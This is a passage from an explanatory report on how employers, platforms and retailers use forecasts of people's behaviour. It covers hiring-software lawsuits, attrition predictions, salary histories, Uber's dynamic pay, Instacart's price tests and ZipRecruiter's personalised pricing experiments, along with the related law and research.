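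The agency rescinded the circular in 2025 under the Trump administration. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, points out that this did not change the Act. A judge can still adopt the same reading, though the plaintiffs can no longer present it as the regulator's current position. The withdrawal probably also leaves more enforcement to private lawsuits like this one.

The case has moved from California state court to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by the start of September, according to Epstein Becker Green. If she rejects the motion, the plaintiffs will still have to prove what Eightfold collected and how employers used it.

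A final victory for the plaintiffs could be expensive for the industry. The complaint cites damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation under the federal Act, and at least $10,000 under a similar California law. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the employer might also have to send the other 950 people their reports and wait for corrections. That depends on whether ranking an applicant 600th counts as a decision against her. The plaintiffs' lawyers treat a lower ranking as an adverse action, which would make the duty very broad. But if only a formal rejection counted, an employer could avoid the duty by never reading her application.

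### Workday and the separate question of discrimination

In the other leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, another supplier of hiring software, in February 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

Much of the case rests on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a tool's results can be discriminatory without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Suppose a tool passes 20% of applicants under 40 and 10% of equally qualified applicants over 40. The older applicants may have a claim even if the model wasn't given anyone's age, because it could have relied on something correlated with age, such as a graduation date. Telling all the applicants their scores would not fix this. A vendor that compiled scores in secret could still violate the Fair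 Credit Reporting Act even if both groups passed at the same rate. Kistler and Bhaumik's consumer-report claim therefore doesn't require them to show that Eightfold's algorithm is biased.

Secrecy makes discrimination harder to prove, because a rejected applicant knows only her own result. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that legal privilege may protect bias tests that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, but the plaintiffs can obtain the underlying data on how the tools performed.

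In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was liable as the employers' agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Workforce Bulletin quotes the judge as writing that treating software differently from human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin applied similar reasoning to California's employment discrimination law. Citing a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, she held that an agent is "directly liable" for its own part in the regulated activity, and rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if the employer was liable too. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she also allowed claims from people outside California, because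 the plaintiffs allege that Workday develops and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. One plaintiff may pursue a claim that the software treats signs of medical leave, such as gaps in employment, as a proxy for disability. Judge Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

None of this establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. The June decision determines which claims can go forward, and in July the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on age bias, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

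The decision does not settle Kistler's case either, and it could help Eightfold. Under Mobley's theory, the vendor is part of the employer's hiring operation, so Eightfold can argue that its tool works inside that operation and does not supply a report to a third party. The plaintiffs' best answer is probably that a company can act for an employer and still give it outside information, as background-check firms do.

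### hiQ's forecasts of who would leave

An employer can also buy forecasts about its current employees. hiQ Labs, a San Francisco data company, sold a product called Keeper that used public LinkedIn profiles to identify employees whom other firms were likely to recruit. hiQ said employers could then offer valued staff a bonus, training or a better role.

Suppose replacing an employee would cost $30,000, and the forecast gives her a 50% chance of leaving this year. If a $5,000 bonus would cut that to 20%, the employer would save $9,000 in replacement costs on average, or $4,000 after paying the bonus. A colleague who does the same work has a 10% chance of leaving. Even if the same bonus guaranteed he would stay, it would save only $3,000 on average, so the employer has no reason to pay it, just as an insurer has no reason to offer a loyal customer a discount.

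The same 50% can keep her from being promoted. If the new role requires $10,000 of training and is worth $30,000 to the employer when the person stays, the employer gains an average of $5,000 by promoting her and $17,000 by promoting a colleague with a 90% chance of staying. Even if she would be better in the role and worth $40,000, the employer would gain only $10,000 on average by choosing her.

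But the promotion might persuade her to stay. If it raised her chance of staying to 90%, promoting her would be worth $26,000, and the employer should choose her. A forecast of who will leave doesn't include her chance of staying if promoted. An employer that takes the 50% as fixed may pass her over, which gives her a reason to leave and makes the forecast more likely to come true.

A mistaken forecast can also do more damage at work than in insurance. An insurer that wrongly expects a driver to leave may give her a discount she didn't need. If an employee updates her profile because she finished a course, her employer may wrongly expect her to resign and deny her a promotion, and she may never find out why.

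### What the LinkedIn litigation settled

In May 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop copying profiles. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction that kept its access open while the case continued. The main question was whether collecting pages that anyone can view breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. The Ninth Circuit found serious doubt about whether the law covers public pages, which was enough for a preliminary injunction but did not settle the question.

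LinkedIn also argued that it was protecting its members' privacy. Its "Do Not Broadcast" setting let people update a profile without alerting their contacts, and some presumably used it to hide a job search from their employer. The appeals court was unimpressed, partly because LinkedIn's own product for recruiters let them follow people and receive alerts when a profile changed. That is a fair criticism of LinkedIn, but it doesn't address the worry of an employee whose boss receives the alert. A recruiter who learns that she may be ready to move can strengthen her position by bringing her another offer, while her employer can use the same news against her.

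hiQ eventually lost on other grounds. In late 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and through contractors who had created fake accounts. A judgment agreed by both companies that December ordered hiQ to pay $500,000, stop scraping and delete the data. By then it was no longer in business.

The two companies were disputing access to the profiles, and no employee was a party. The courts therefore never decided whether an employer may act on a forecast that an employee will resign, or whether it has to tell her about the forecast.

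The Fair Credit Reporting Act might sometimes require an employer to tell a worker about a forecast of whether she will resign, because the Act's definition of employment purposes includes promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring. A 2024 CFPB circular gave such forecasts as an example of the reports it covered, but it has since been withdrawn, so the argument for disclosure now rests on the wording of the Act. That argument is weaker when an employer builds the forecast from its own pay, attendance and performance records, which the Act exempts.

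California's legislature took a more direct approach at the end of August 2026, when it passed the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill that would prohibit employers from using automated systems for "predictive behavior analysis" of workers. That phrase could cover forecasts of resignation, whether the employer buys them or makes them. When Epstein Becker Green described the bill in September, it was awaiting a decision by Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

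## Pay offers based on what a worker is expected to accept

The simplest forecast of the wage a job applicant will accept is the wage she earns now. An employer that knows she makes $50,000 can guess that she would move for slightly more, even if her work is worth far more. *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?* (Barach and Horton, 2020) cites a survey in which half of American workers said their employer had learned their previous pay. In more than 80% of those cases, the employer knew before making an offer.

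Suppose an applicant earns either $50,000 or $62,000, with equal chances, and would change jobs for another $1,000. An employer that knows her salary offers her $51,000 or $63,000. An employer that doesn't know it has to pick one figure. If her work would be worth $80,000 to the employer, it does better to offer $63,000, which she is certain to accept, and keep $17,000. An offer of $51,000 would leave it $29,000, but she would accept only half the time, for an average of $14,500. So if she earns $50,000, she gets $12,000 a year more from an employer that doesn't know her salary.

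If she would be worth only $70,000 to the employer, the lower offer becomes more profitable. An offer of $63,000 leaves the employer $7,000, while $51,000 leaves it $19,000 half the time, or $9,500 on average. The employer therefore offers $51,000. If she earns $62,000, she declines, although both would have gained from a move at $63,000. Hiding past pay can thus raise some wages and prevent some hires.

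### Salary histories for sale

An employer can learn an applicant's past pay without asking her. Equifax, one of the large American credit bureaus, runs a database of pay records called The Work Number, which holds more than 823 million employee records from nearly 5 million employers, according to The Work Number's website. Employers and their payroll providers add new data every pay period. A report on a worker can include her dates of employment, job title and salary history, and the buyers include employers, lenders and government agencies, according to the CFPB's *The Work Number*.

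According to The Work Number's account of the process, Equifax treats a worker's signature on an application for a job, mortgage or flat as consent to a report. Workers can get a copy of their file, dispute mistakes and see who has requested their data in the past 24 months. They can also freeze the file, but this might delay a mortgage application because lenders use the same database.

Equifax sells a worker's pay record to the employer, which makes its own forecast of what she will accept. If the employer orders the report after agreeing a salary with her, it can check what she said about her past pay, but the offer is already made. If it orders the report earlier, she can no longer bluff about what she earns. Some states have tried to stop employers from getting an applicant's pay history this way. Connecticut's law bars an employer from asking an applicant about her pay or directing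 a third party to ask, according to a summary by the background-check firm Corporate Screening. The law makes exceptions for applicants who volunteer the figure and for checks that another law specifically authorises.

### What employers do without the figure

Barach and Horton studied a field experiment in an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Over 14 days in late 2014, the platform randomly divided the employers who posted jobs into a group of 2,948 and a group of 2,974. Both groups could see each applicant's ratings, experience and requested wage, but only the first group could also see the hourly wage the applicant had earned in past jobs on the platform.

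Employers who couldn't see applicants' past wages opened about 7% more applications and questioned about 13% more applicants. They were also slightly more likely to hire someone (43% against 40%), and the people they hired had previously earned 13% less, averaging $9.00 an hour instead of $10.33. Barach and Horton found no sign that the work turned out worse, though their estimates were imprecise. When the platform restored the wage histories, the employers seem to have gone back to asking fewer questions, so they probably didn't think the extra effort was worth it.

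The effect on bargaining is less certain. Most freelancers got the wage they had asked for, but about one in eight negotiated. Those who did got an average of 88% of their original request if the employer could see their past wages, and 96% if the employer couldn't. This fits with employers using past pay to judge how little a worker would accept, but there were only 105 negotiations in each group.

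Employers who couldn't see past wages still had a more direct clue to a worker's reservation price, since every applicant had already named a figure. The applicants didn't know that some employers couldn't see their wage history. If they had known, the lower-paid ones might have asked for more, and employers would have had less reason to seek them out as bargains.

A worker's current salary can indicate her ability as well as what she will accept. To find out how recruiters interpret it, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, hired hundreds of recruiters to assess more than 2,000 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters didn't know that the job and the applicants were invented. For every extra dollar of current salary that an applicant disclosed, they raised their estimate of her typical competing offer by 77 cents, the most they would pay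 her by 65 cents, and their actual offer by 68 cents. They thus took salary as evidence of both her ability and her alternatives, but more of her alternatives.

Recruiters assumed that applicants who didn't disclose their pay were less able and had worse job options elsewhere, and offered them less. Yet they called these applicants back more often, apparently because they expected to be able to pay them less. Disclosing a high salary makes an applicant less likely to get an offer, but raises the offer if she gets one.

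### Bans on asking about past pay

By May 2025, 22 American states and 24 local governments had banned employers from asking applicants about their pay history, according to Tunc (2025). Supporters argue that when an employer bases an offer on past pay, a woman whose last employer underpaid her carries that loss into her next job. Under Alabama's weaker rule, employers may ask but may not refuse to hire someone because she won't answer, according to Seyfarth's *50 State Equal Pay Reference Guide*.

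Studies disagree about whether the bans narrow the pay gap between men and women. Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, found that women's earnings rose by 1% relative to men's in states with bans. The change came mainly from people who had recently switched jobs, the group a ban should affect. *US Salary History Bans* (2022) found that the gap narrowed by two percentage points.

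Davis, Ouimet and Wang (2022), in *Hidden Performance*, studied public employees in 36 states and found no overall narrowing of the gender pay gap under salary history bans. New hires' wages fell by 3%, which Davis and colleagues attribute to employers losing a useful sign of an applicant's productivity. Among the new hires most likely to have faced discrimination, women's wages did rise by 1.5% relative to men's.

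The most worrying finding is that hiring and job switching fell after salary history bans, and fell more for women. The March 2026 revision of *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps* (Sran, Vetter and Walsh, 2020) reports this drop, which helps explain why the overall pay gap widened. Wages rose for both sexes, as they would if workers had gained bargaining power, but workers also ended up in jobs that suited them less well.

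Sran and colleagues found higher wages alongside fewer hires, as in the example of the $63,000 and $51,000 offers, so their result is at least consistent with simple bargaining. It is also a reason for caution about bans, because a law that hides past pay removes both the employer's forecast of what an applicant will accept and information that would have led some employers to offer more. The bans may also affect firms' investment. *Silencing Salary Talk* reports that companies cut capital spending and research after a ban, while their productivity and profits rose at first and then lost some of the gain.

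Employers can also learn a worker's salary despite a ban on asking, sometimes because the worker volunteers it. *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024) found that 28% of American workers surveyed in 2019 and 2021 had volunteered their salary even where a ban prevented employers from asking. IZA's *Do salary history bans really help level the playing field* reports that men were 12 percentage points more likely than women to do so, and that a further 47% of workers would disclose if they thought other candidates were doing it. This is the unravelling described earlier in the model of buyers who can prove what they would pay, but it is incomplete. *US Salary History Bans* concluded that voluntary disclosure did not undo the bans' effect.

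A recruiter can also ask an applicant for her "salary expectations", and her answer usually reveals roughly what she earns. *Salary Matching and Pay Cut Reduction for Job Seekers with Loss Aversion* (2025) models an employer that has only this kind of imprecise signal of current pay. The employer still tries to match what it thinks she earns, so its offers cluster near her old salary instead of matching it exactly.

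### Uber's pay before and after 2023

An app that hands out work has more information about a worker than a salary history provides. Uber records the share of offered trips that each driver accepts, and it can make each driver a new pay offer many times a day.

When Uber started in Britain, it charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, first in London. It now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and its share varies from trip to trip. The calculation uses the place, the time and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. The probability that the driver or the passenger will cancel is a publicly known factor, and it is a forecast of choice.

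Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. But data protection law entitles them to a copy of the data Uber holds on them, which includes fares. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws on the files of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, to pool the files.

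| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of fares, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of fares, mean | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract fuel, insurance and other costs. Hourly pay fell by 14% including waiting time and by 3% excluding it, so most of the fall came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

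Uber's average share stayed the same while the median rose because the shares became uneven. If Uber keeps 15%, 29% and 31% of three drivers' fares, the mean is still 25%, but it takes more from two of the three than it did under the old flat rate. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. After paying drivers, Uber kept an average of £11.70 for each hour a driver was on a trip, 38% more than before, although the earlier period includes the pandemic.

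Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on drivers' hourly pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Drivers in the study complained of an influx of newcomers, and a larger workforce would lengthen drivers' waits between trips even under the old formula. The drivers had also volunteered through a campaign group, so people with a grievance may be over-represented. The change in how Uber divides fares is firmer evidence, because the new system itself makes the split vary from trip to trip.

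### Whether Uber targets individual drivers

In an earnings call in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described the company's focus as "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and spoke of targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and patterns of behaviour. That could mean offering less to a driver who rarely refuses. It could also mean offering a driver who is about to finish work a trip towards her home, which she would accept for less than a trip the other way.

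The Oxford data can't show which it is, because a driver's file lists what Uber paid her but not what it offered, or would have offered, another driver for the same trip. A direct test would need two drivers in the same place at the same time, with different habits of accepting work, and a record of what Uber offered each of them.

Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance, duration and time of day. Models trained on earlier years predicted 2023 pay very poorly, so drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which trips paid well. But a model trained on 2023 accounted for 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Most of the variation therefore depends on the trip, which is indirect evidence against large pay differences between drivers but doesn't rule out small ones. Long trips pay much more than short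 ones, so a model can account for most of the variation and still miss a 5% cut for a driver who accepts every offer.

Drivers whose pay held up or rose after 2023 tended to accept slightly more of their offers than drivers whose pay fell. If Uber paid compliant drivers less, the drivers who accept nearly everything should have been the ones who lost out. This is weak evidence against targeting, because the difference was small and accepting more trips also means less time waiting.

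Some drivers suspect that refusing a trip leads to fewer offers. One described turning down two trips and then wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" As the earlier example of the $50 limit showed, a buyer known to refuse bad offers can gain from an accurate forecast, because the seller has to meet her terms. A driver is in a weaker position when others are waiting nearby, because Uber can send the trip to one of them and doesn't pay her for the time she then spends waiting.

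Uber rejected the study, saying it did "not recognise the figures", and called some of the claims "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that its share, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years, and that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. In a longer statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said British drivers took home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before.

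Some of this doesn't contradict the study. Binns and colleagues also found a stable average share, and total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people are driving for longer. Uber's method does differ from the study's, because Uber excludes passenger discounts and third-party fees when it calculates its share. Uber could settle much of the argument by publishing the fare and the driver's pay for each trip, but it gives drivers only a weekly average.

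### Algorithmic wage discrimination

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, made the best-known case against this kind of pay in her 2023 article *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*. She uses the term to mean paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, based on formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about location, demand and each worker's behaviour. The term doesn't require unequal treatment by race or sex.

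Dubal's argument draws on years of research among ride-hail drivers in California, who told her that working for the apps felt like gambling. A driver can't predict what she will earn in an evening, and an occasional good fare or bonus keeps her driving. Dubal objects that this way of setting pay breaks with a long-standing expectation that people who do the same work get the same pay, and that workers can't count on earning more by working harder or longer. She doesn't think transparency would be enough, since a driver who understood the formula would still be paid according to it. She wants a ban that workers cannot waive.

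The Oxford study supports Dubal on unpredictability, at least for the period just after the change. It gives less support to the idea that Uber sets each driver's pay according to what that driver will accept. Dubal's definition doesn't depend on that idea, because it also covers pay that varies with place and demand. A ban that broad would be hard to justify, because some of this variation helps passengers. Higher pay on a wet Friday night brings out drivers when passengers need them, and every driver who turns up is offered the same terms. Paying one of two drivers less for an identical trip because she is short of money gives passengers a slightly lower fare at most. A rule against using personal data to set pay would prohibit only the second practice, but it would leave much of the unpredictability that Dubal's drivers complained about.

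Ordinary employers have long paid people differently for the same work, often by matching what they earned before. An employee can at least ask her colleagues what they make and raise any difference with her manager. Comparing pay is hard for a driver, even with a friend's help, because no two trips are quite alike.

### The claim about nurses' debts

One claim about pay has spread much further than the evidence for it. Hospitals and care homes use apps to hire nurses for single shifts, and these apps are said to look up a nurse's credit card debt and offer her less if she owes a lot, on the theory that she can't afford to refuse.

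The writer Cory Doctorow has repeated the claim in essays and talks. Its source appears to be *Uber for Nursing*, a report that Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda wrote for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in December 2024. The report relies largely on interviews with 29 nurses and nursing assistants. The interviews are good evidence of what the apps offered people, what fees they charged and how it felt to compete for shifts. They can't establish which data went into an offer, because nurses see the rate but not how it was calculated. Proof would require a company's records, a contract with a data broker, or a comparison of offers to nurses who differ only in how much they owe.

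Policy papers make a more general version of the claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) warns that scores from data brokers and other third parties can affect workers' schedules and wages. As evidence, it links to a help page about background checks at Instawork, a staffing app. A background check may determine whether a worker gets work, but that is different from lowering her pay rate because she is in debt.

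The claim about debt is still plausible. Data about people's finances are sold in the United States, and they would be useful to a company that wanted to know who will accept a low rate. But a staffing app already has a record of which shifts a nurse took last month and at what rate. Based on the research on prediction described earlier, that record would probably predict her next decision better than her credit card balance would. The claim should count as an allegation until someone supports it with a document or a test.

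### Rules on pay set by algorithm

Several American states are considering bills on the use of monitoring and personal data to set pay. Most of the proposals would either ban the practice or require employers to tell workers about it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Notice does little for a worker who has no other job options. A ban does more, but violations are hard to detect because a payslip doesn't show why a bonus disappeared or how the software chose a rate.

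The Federation's memo therefore concentrates on payroll and timekeeping software, where data about a worker are used to set pay. It proposes that employers record the data behind each pay decision, the rule that applied, any later changes and the person who approved them. State insurance regulators face the same problem when they check whether a rating plan contains a forecast of customer loyalty, and Allstate's Maryland filing shows what such a record can reveal.

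Colorado has a narrower law that requires ride-hail companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it. A driver in Denver can therefore learn how much of the fare the company keeps, which a driver in London can't. She still can't tell whether another driver would have got a better offer. The bans on salary questions don't help her either, because they restrict what employers ask applicants, and a platform already has its own record of what she accepted.

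In the European Union, member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive limits how platforms such as Uber use workers' data, requires human oversight of automated decisions and gives workers a right to have some of those decisions reviewed. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that the directive covers only platform work, so it doesn't apply to a warehouse or shop that uses similar software on its own staff. The GDPR does apply there, but an employer can handle data lawfully and still set unfair schedules or unreasonable targets.

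The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, and the commissioner in charge hoped it would be adopted in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to cover every sector, hold employers responsible for software they buy, and let unions bargain over a system before an employer introduces it. Bargaining would suit this problem better than individual rights do, because a single driver's file reveals little about how Uber sets pay. The Oxford study was possible only because 258 drivers pooled their files.

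The widest-reaching of the new rules is Convention 193, a treaty on platform work. The conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted it on 12 June 2026. Platforms in countries that ratify it will have to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them, allocate tasks and make decisions affecting their work. Workers will be able to ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions and for access to their data, according to Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026).

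The group welcomes the treaty but criticises some of its language on automated decisions as vague. The decisions the treaty lists as open to review, with a human involved, include withholding pay, suspending a worker and closing her account. Low pay offers are not among these, and a platform could argue that a driver who dislikes an offer is free to turn it down.

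## Retail prices based on what a shopper is expected to pay

A shop that wants to know what its customers will pay can hire a pricing intermediary, a firm that sells pricing software or advice. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight such firms to explain what they sold, what data they used and who their clients were. The agency can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

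The FTC (2025) published interim findings the following January, drawing on documents from six of the eight companies: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothes shops, car rental companies and online casinos.

Some vendors' software recommends prices, either for a group of stores or for a single buyer. Other software groups shoppers by what they have done or will probably do next, so that a client can decide who gets a coupon. Ranking software changes the order in which products appear on a shopper's screen, so two people may see the same prices but different products first.

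The tools can record which items a shopper leaves unbought in her cart, how much of a video she watches and where she moves her mouse. They can combine this with her location, past purchases and records from data brokers. If she sorts products from cheapest to most expensive, a tool might infer that she is short of money. Clients often seemed to supply the customer data themselves. In those cases the intermediary sells a shop a better way to use its own records, whereas Verisk sells insurers facts from other companies' records.

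In its findings, the FTC's staff used hypothetical examples to illustrate what the tools could do, and did not report that any particular shop had done these things. In one example, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional buyers of weight-loss supplements but not to regular buyers, who will probably buy anyway. This resembles how an insurer treats loyal drivers. In another, a shop infers from an order of baby formula with fast delivery that the buyer is a hurried parent who may care less about price.

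The findings don't show how often shops charge people different prices, or how much more anyone paid. Some of the firms objected that their tools don't set prices for individuals. Several claimed to raise clients' revenue by 2% to 5% or their margins by 1% to 4%, but a shop could make similar gains by setting better prices for everyone.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to let staff publish, according to the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against, accused the outgoing majority of rushing out a few months' work to get a press release before President Trump took office (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

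Ferguson now chairs the FTC, which opened a new inquiry into personalised prices and pay in October 2026 (FTC, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the orders this time went to sellers, namely JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Sellers have records of what each customer paid, so their answers could fill the main gap in the earlier study.

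### Instacart's price tests

In 2022 Instacart, an American app for ordering groceries from local shops, bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. Instacart assured retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers exposed price tests on Instacart. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025 they ran four sessions by video call and one in a conference room. In each session, the volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 products in their carts. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

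The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 submissions, because many of the others were missing products or had the wrong size or store. The people in the conference room, about a mile from the store, saw the same pattern as those on the video calls, so a shopper's location probably doesn't explain the differences.

About 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others.

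Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. Groundwork Collaborative applied that to Instacart's estimate of a four-person household's grocery spending and got about $1,200 a year, which is roughly the difference between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. A household whose group changed from test to test would pay much less than $1,200 extra compared with the cheapest basket, and might pay nothing extra compared with a single price for everyone.

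Instacart told the researchers that most customers see a "standard price". If so, some of the tests were mainly discounts. At the Seattle store, 62% of volunteers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and only 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. At a Target in Ohio, by contrast, most people saw a middle price for pasta, while others saw a higher or lower one.

Instacart also said that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. The volunteers' results fit that claim. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, in the Target tests, past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful differences. But 193 people spread over five tests are too few to rule out small differences, and Instacart has information about its customers that the questionnaire didn't cover.

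Instacart also said, less accurately, that retailers set and control their prices on the app. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices shown there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025, and the tests ended within two weeks. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters reported an FTC investigation that the agency would not confirm. Instacart agreed that week to refund $60 million in a settlement over delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests. In January, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing and its agreements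 with retailers and brands.

On 22 December Instacart announced that shoppers ordering the same products from the same store at the same time would see the same prices. It repeated that the tests had never used personal data or individual shopping behaviour. Retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on the app. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on people's behaviour to choose who gets them.

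### How a random test can lead to a personal price

In personalised pricing, the seller estimates what a shopper will pay and then chooses her price. In a random price test, the seller assigns prices at random, without forecasting anything about the shoppers. Two people with identical habits may see different prices, and a rich shopper is as likely as a poor one to get the low price.

But a random test produces the data a seller needs for that estimate. Suppose a box of eggs costs a shop $3. The shop randomly assigns 1,000 shoppers to see a price of $4 and another 1,000 to see $4.80. Each group contains 500 regular customers and 500 occasional ones.

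| | Buy at $4 | Shop's gain | Buy at $4.80 | Shop's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 regular customers | 300 | $300 | 290 | $522 |
| 500 occasional customers | 200 | $200 | 100 | $180 |

If the shop must choose one price, it earns the most at $4.80, making $702 from 1,000 shoppers. If it matches the test results to its customer records, it can charge regulars $4.80 and occasional customers $4, and earn $722. The shop can therefore learn whom to charge more from a test that used no personal data to set prices.

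Varying prices at random makes the data useful because it lets a seller measure directly how customers respond to different prices. Shiller, without such data, had to rely on assumptions to estimate how Netflix's customers would respond.

Instacart's programme was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). A grocer can use that knowledge to set a single price for everyone, and neither the volunteers' data nor Instacart's statements show that anyone used it to set prices for individuals. Doing so would not have been hard, though. Groundwork Collaborative found that Instacart already offered retailers tools to target offers at new or existing customers, or at people who live near a competing store.

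### ZipRecruiter's two experiments

In 2015, ZipRecruiter, a job site that charges employers a monthly fee, tested random prices and then used the results to set personal ones. Dubé and Misra designed the experiments with the company and analysed them in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022). The customers were businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill, so the results may not apply to people buying groceries.

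In the first experiment, 7,867 potential ZipRecruiter customers filled in a form about their company and the job they were hiring for, then saw one of ten monthly prices between $19 and $399. The normal price was $99. At $19, 36% signed up, compared with 24% at $99 and 11% at $399. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so its revenue was nearly all profit. It made about $24 per potential customer at $99 and $44 at $399, so its normal price was far too low to maximize profit.

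Dubé and Misra then modelled how each customer would respond to a price p:

chance of signing up = 1 / (1 + e^(b × p − a))

Here a reflects how much the customer wants the service, and b how strongly the price puts it off. Both depend on the customer's answers to the form, such as its state, the kind of job and the benefits it offers, which Dubé and Misra turned into 133 yes-or-no variables. To keep the model from fitting coincidences, they used a method called LASSO, which drops variables that add little, and ran it 100 times on reweighted data to see how uncertain the estimates were. For each customer, they looked for the price that maximised

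p × chance of signing up

averaged over the 100 runs.

The model was not very good at predicting individual decisions. Its predictions of who would sign up were right for 76.9% of the customers held back from training, about as accurate as assuming that nobody would. But for pricing, it only had to separate customers who would tolerate a higher price from those who wouldn't.

The model's best uniform price was $327. Its best personal prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so these were extrapolations beyond the data. ZipRecruiter's managers refused to charge anyone more than $499, partly because they feared losing goodwill.

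The second experiment tested the forecasts on new customers that autumn. ZipRecruiter randomly assigned each one the old price, a uniform price of $249 or a personal price of up to $499.

| Price | Signed up | Revenue per potential customer | Model's forecast of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 | $25.50 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 | $38.37 |
| Personal | 15% | $41.59 | $41.05 |

The forecasts for the two new pricing schemes were very accurate. Personal prices brought in 84% more than the old price, but most of that gain came from charging everybody more. They brought in 10% more than charging everyone $249, and Dubé and Misra estimated an 87% probability that personal prices really were more profitable.

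### What ZipRecruiter's customers gained and lost

To estimate how personal prices affect customers, Dubé and Misra compared them with the best uniform price. Their figures are model estimates, averaged across potential customers.

| Pricing | Revenue | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| $327 for everyone | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal, no limit | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

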